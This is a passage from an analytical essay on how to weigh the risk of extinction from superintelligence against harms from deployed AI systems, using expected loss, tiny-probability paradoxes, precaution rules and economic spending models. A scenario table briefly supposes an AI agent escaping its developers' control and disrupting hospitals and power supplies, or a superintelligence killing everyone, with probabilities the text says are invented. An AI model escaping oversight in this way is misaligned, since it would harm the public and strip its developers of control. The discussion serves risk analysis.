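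Price suggests using commercial aviation's safety record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. If *p* were 1 in 10 million, the expected loss in the example would be 800 lives. If *p* were 1 in 100,000, it would be 100 times Price's limit, but the expected loss of 80,000 lives would still be less than half the expected loss from deployed systems. A risk can therefore be well worth investigating even when another risk has a larger expected loss.

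The rule also does not show how much to spend. Thorstad argues that the present level of concern about extinction from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. He mentions the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received to work on the problem, and a California bill aimed largely at existential risk. He adds that if the arguments for the danger are weak, work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive. Price and Thorstad can both be right, because a response that costs more should have better evidence behind it, and a large programme or a new law costs far more than a few researchers.

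### Ignoring very small probabilities

Without some limit, a low bar would let anyone block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet positive.

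A threat works the same way. A stranger might claim that a certain AI project will lead to 10³⁰ deaths across the galaxy. If you give this a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Price considers this a reasonable objection to his rule but thinks it has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The example supports him. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, superintelligence cannot rank first when the probability of disaster is below 1 in 40,000, so a stranger cannot change the ranking by inventing a larger number of lives at stake. The problem returns if someone also counts vast numbers of future people.

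The St Petersburg game raises a similar problem. You toss a coin until it lands heads and win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are:

$$\tfrac12\times 2+\tfrac14\times 4+\tfrac18\times 8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots$$

The expected winnings are infinite, so someone who maximised them would give everything they owned to play, even though three times out of four they would win $4 or less. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This rule is called *Nicolausian discounting* after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

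It is hard to say how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a superintelligence with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone would be ignored, although its expected loss is twice that of deployed systems. People also take precautions against smaller risks, such as wearing a seat belt on a trip with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that seat belts are sensible because they reduce a person's overall risk (about 5% over 50,000 such trips), and that this does not justify every sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of something enormous.

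A rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold can miss a larger risk made up of many small ones. For example, a 1% chance of catastrophe can be divided into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each with its own weapon, date and place. Each scenario then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude them all, and the whole 1% risk would be ignored. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes a related point about lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored. Defenders of the rule need a way to decide which small probabilities to keep, and some ways of doing this bring back the extreme conclusions the rule is meant to avoid.

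Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest a rule that adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, rather than judging each outcome separately, and ignores them only if the total is below the threshold. The 1,000 scenarios would then count as a 1% chance of extinction. This is a clear improvement, though Beckstead and Thomas reject the revised rule too.

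The same problem affects funding decisions. A grant might reduce *p* by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%. A funder who ignored differences that small would reject every such grant, even though 1,000 of them would cut *p* by a tenth.

### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show why every rule for handling tiny probabilities is hard to accept. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you almost certainly die that night.

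Every exchange looked worthwhile, but the result is terrible. A theory can respond in three ways:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the final ticket, and more generally gives up any certain good for a tiny chance of something good enough.
- A *timid* theory refuses at some point, even if the devil offers to multiply the years by a trillion for a minute fall in probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

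Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call *fanaticism*, which Hayden Wilkinson defended at length in 2022. The main reason to accept it is that timidity has strange consequences too. Imagine you have a 10% chance of winning a raffle, and a machine will save 1,000 lives if you win. An engineer offers you a plainly better machine, which saves 10,000 lives if you win but has a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The next machine saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs.

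After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or none if the fault occurs. Since every machine was better than the one before, the last should be better than the original. But its chance of saving anyone is 9.9% instead of 10%, and a timid theory may imply that no number of extra lives can make up for the lower chance.

Timidity can also make our decisions depend on things we cannot affect. The most natural reason for being timid is that value has an upper limit. In that case, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost no value if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible.

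Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity. According to Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, a fanatic must prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good, and nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible. The fanatic would therefore have to spend their life pursuing tiny differences in that chance, and even 200,000 or 8 billion deaths would matter only through their effect on it.

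A limit on how bad things can get would prevent a tiny chance of an enormous loss from dominating every decision. For example, someone could measure the badness of *n* deaths like this:

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\left(1-e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}\right)$$

The badness of 200,000 deaths is then about 181,000, and the badness of 8 billion deaths is one million, the limit. Superintelligence would rank first only if *p* were above 18%. But this implies that killing everyone would be less than six times as bad as killing 200,000 people, which is hard to believe. Beckstead and Thomas likewise doubt that more suffering matters less when there is already a lot of it.

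Aversion to risk has the opposite effect. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A simple version squares the probability of avoiding the catastrophe, which roughly doubles the weight of a small *p* and lowers the break-even point to 1 in 80,000.

Every known rule for weighing tiny probabilities has serious drawbacks, but comparing these two AI risks rarely requires one. A probability of 0.4% or 5% is not tiny, and people act on such probabilities when they buy insurance. The paradox matters mainly to someone who thinks *p* is below 1 in 40,000 but wants to rank superintelligence first for the sake of future generations.

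### Ranges of probability

All these rules require a value for *p*, and perhaps nobody can give one. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence about very improbable outcomes is usually too coarse to support a definite figure, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat the probability as zero. But if we can't tell from the evidence whether a probability is one in a million or zero, we may not be able to rule out one in 10,000 either, so rounding down is only one possible response.

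Another approach is to use a range for *p*. If *p* lies between 0.4% and 5%, the whole range is above the break-even point, so superintelligence ranks first by expected loss even if people disagree about the exact number. If *p* lies between one in a million and 5%, the expected loss could be anything from 8,000 to 400 million lives, and the range alone does not settle the ranking.

Superintelligence ranks as the greater risk whether we take the ordinary or the geometric average of the two ends, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 100. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, or 200 million expected deaths. The geometric average, which treats each tenfold difference equally, is about 1 in 4,500, or 1.8 million. The evidence does not favour either method.

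### Precaution and worst cases

A worst-case rule ignores probabilities and gives priority to the danger with the worst possible outcome, so it ranks superintelligence first whenever *p* is above zero. The rule is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but it would give the same ranking if *p* were 1 in 10³⁰, and it would always put the stranger's galactic disaster first.

The rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst case often fails to decide between actions. If a government halts AI research, it might lose a tool that could have stopped a deadly pandemic, but if it allows the research, the result might be a dangerous superintelligence. If both choices carry some chance of extinction, their worst cases are equally bad.

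Under a milder form of precaution, uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious and irreversible harm. This is sensible, and it supports testing AI systems before release. But it gives no way to rank the two kinds of risk, because some harms from deployed systems are also serious and irreversible.

Applied to the example, the rules have very different thresholds:

| Rule | Superintelligence ranks first if *p* is |
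|---|---|
| Expected loss, people alive today | Above 1 in 40,000 |
| Expected loss, with 80 billion future people | Above 1 in 440,000 |
| The risk matrix described above | Above 80% |
| Expected loss, ignoring *p* below 1 in 10,000 | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| A limit on badness of one million | Above 18% |
| Double weight on the worst outcome | Above 1 in 80,000 |
| Worst case | Above zero |

### When the argument itself may be wrong

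A very low estimate of *p* is only as reliable as the argument behind it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the danger from particle colliders. The chance that the reasoning contains a mistake is surely much greater than that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Let *a* be the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, *b* the probability if it is flawed, and *f* the chance of a flaw. The overall probability is then:

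$$p=a(1-f)+bf$$

In one example, a study estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the study is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the study's figure.

The same correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a careful study puts the danger from superintelligence at one in a million, which is below the break-even point. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the study is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is:

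$$p=0.000001\times0.95+0.01\times0.05\approx0.0005$$

The probability is now about 1 in 2,000, and the expected loss rises from 8,000 lives to 4 million.

A 5% chance of a flaw is not an excessive estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

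Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in an argument into three kinds: the background theory may be wrong, the model may apply it badly, or the calculations may contain a mistake. For example, an argument that a chip shortage will prevent superintelligence needs a theory of how ability depends on compute, a model of future chip production, and correct arithmetic. If these have a 95%, 90% and 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only about an 85% chance of being sound.

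A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. That would lower the probability of catastrophe in the reader's calculation to about 1 in 38,000, almost exactly the break-even point. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, so two of them may be flawed for the same reason.

The correction also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 95% chance of extinction, but a reader thinks the argument has only a 50% chance of being sound and puts the chance of extinction at 2% if it is unsound, the reader's overall estimate should be 48.5%.

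The method's weakness is that its users usually have to guess how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. The reader's guess of 1% accounted for nearly all of the final figure. If the guess had been one in a million, the result would have stayed at one in a million. A flaw in an argument for safety is not itself evidence of danger, so anyone using the formula needs a separate reason to think the catastrophe is reasonably likely.

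### Matching each severity with its own probability

A common mistake is to take the probability from one kind of system and the severity from another. For example, someone might estimate a 20% chance that an AI agent will escape its developers' control and do serious damage. They then imagine an agent with unlimited compute, which never overlooks a better plan, and conclude that it would kill 8 billion people. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives, but the 20% applies to an agent that makes mistakes and that people can probably stop.

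A physically possible superintelligence might be able to kill everyone with far less than unlimited compute, so the impossibility of unlimited compute doesn't show that superintelligence is harmless.

The remedy is to list each scenario with its own probability. The figures below are invented, and the scenarios do not overlap.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
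| An escaped agent disrupts hospitals and power supplies | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| A stronger system causes a regional disaster | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |
| A physically possible superintelligence kills everyone | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| An agent with unlimited compute kills everyone | 0 | 8 billion | 0 |

The total is about 8 million, so the mistaken calculation was about 200 times too high. In the main example, superintelligence still has a much larger expected loss than deployed systems, but the reason is its own 0.1%, not the escaped agent's 20%.

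The same information can form a curve. For each number of deaths *s*, the curve shows the probability of at least that many. Here it is 22.1% for 1,000 deaths, 2.1% for one million and 0.1% for 8 billion. The expected loss is the area under the curve:

$$E[S]=\int_0^\infty P(S\ge s)\,ds$$

A curve like this makes it harder to combine a probability with the wrong severity, because anyone who claims a 20% chance of 8 billion deaths has to put that point on the curve and defend it. It also shows how the rules differ. Expected loss uses the whole area under the curve, a worst-case rule uses only the far end, and the repaired version of Monton's rule leaves out the part where the probability falls below the threshold.

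### Ranking risks and ranking actions

Even if superintelligence is the larger risk, money spent on reducing it may not do more good than money spent on making deployed systems safer. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. If *p* is 1%, that would mean spending 400 times as much on the risk from superintelligence as on the risks of deployed systems, which would be a mistake if nobody knew how to use the money.

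Suppose a given sum would prevent 10% of the deaths from deployed systems, saving 20,000 lives. To do as well on the other risk, the same sum would have to reduce *p* by:

$$\frac{20{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.0000025$$

How difficult that is depends partly on how large the danger is to begin with:

| Starting value of *p* | Share of the danger the money must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Impossible, because removing all of it would not be enough |
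| 1 in 40,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.025% |
| 10% | 0.0025% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, reducing the danger by one part in 4,000 would be enough. But nobody can measure a change that small, and some projects might make the danger worse. Someone who thinks the danger is great but that no available project would reduce it should spend the money on reducing harm from deployed systems.

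The best use of money also changes as people spend it, because they usually fund the most effective projects first. The decision therefore depends on what the next grant would achieve, not on the total size of each risk. If, for example, successive grants for work on superintelligence would save 30,000, 15,000 and 7,500 expected lives, while grants for deployed systems would save 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000, a funder with four grants should give two to each.

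### What reducing the risk might be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate what reducing that risk is worth. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

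His main calculation makes these assumptions:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that danger.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the danger from 1% to 0.67%. If future people count as much as a population the size of today's, the figure rises to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the danger was small or the spending did little to reduce it.

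A simple check suggests that the main figure is much too high. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years costs one year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person. Under Jones's assumptions, this spending cuts the 1% risk by a quarter, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of the cost. The discrepancy seems to come from mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which treats income as a ten-year total but values a life in multiples of one year's income.

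The check does not show that safety spending is a waste. If the danger were 5% and the other assumptions stayed the same, spending one year's GDP would reduce it by 1.25 percentage points, which would be worth $125,000 per person. Small budgets could also achieve far more per dollar than Jones assumes, because only a few thousand people now work on the problem and the best projects may still lack funding.

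Jones says he cannot give an exact figure, according to Gilson (2026). The firmest part of his argument is the willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, because it follows from values that governments already use. The least certain part is how much danger each dollar would remove. At $10 million a life, saving 20,000 people from deployed systems would be worth up to $200 billion. Reducing *p* by 0.0000025 would be worth the same, but a government could verify only the first result.
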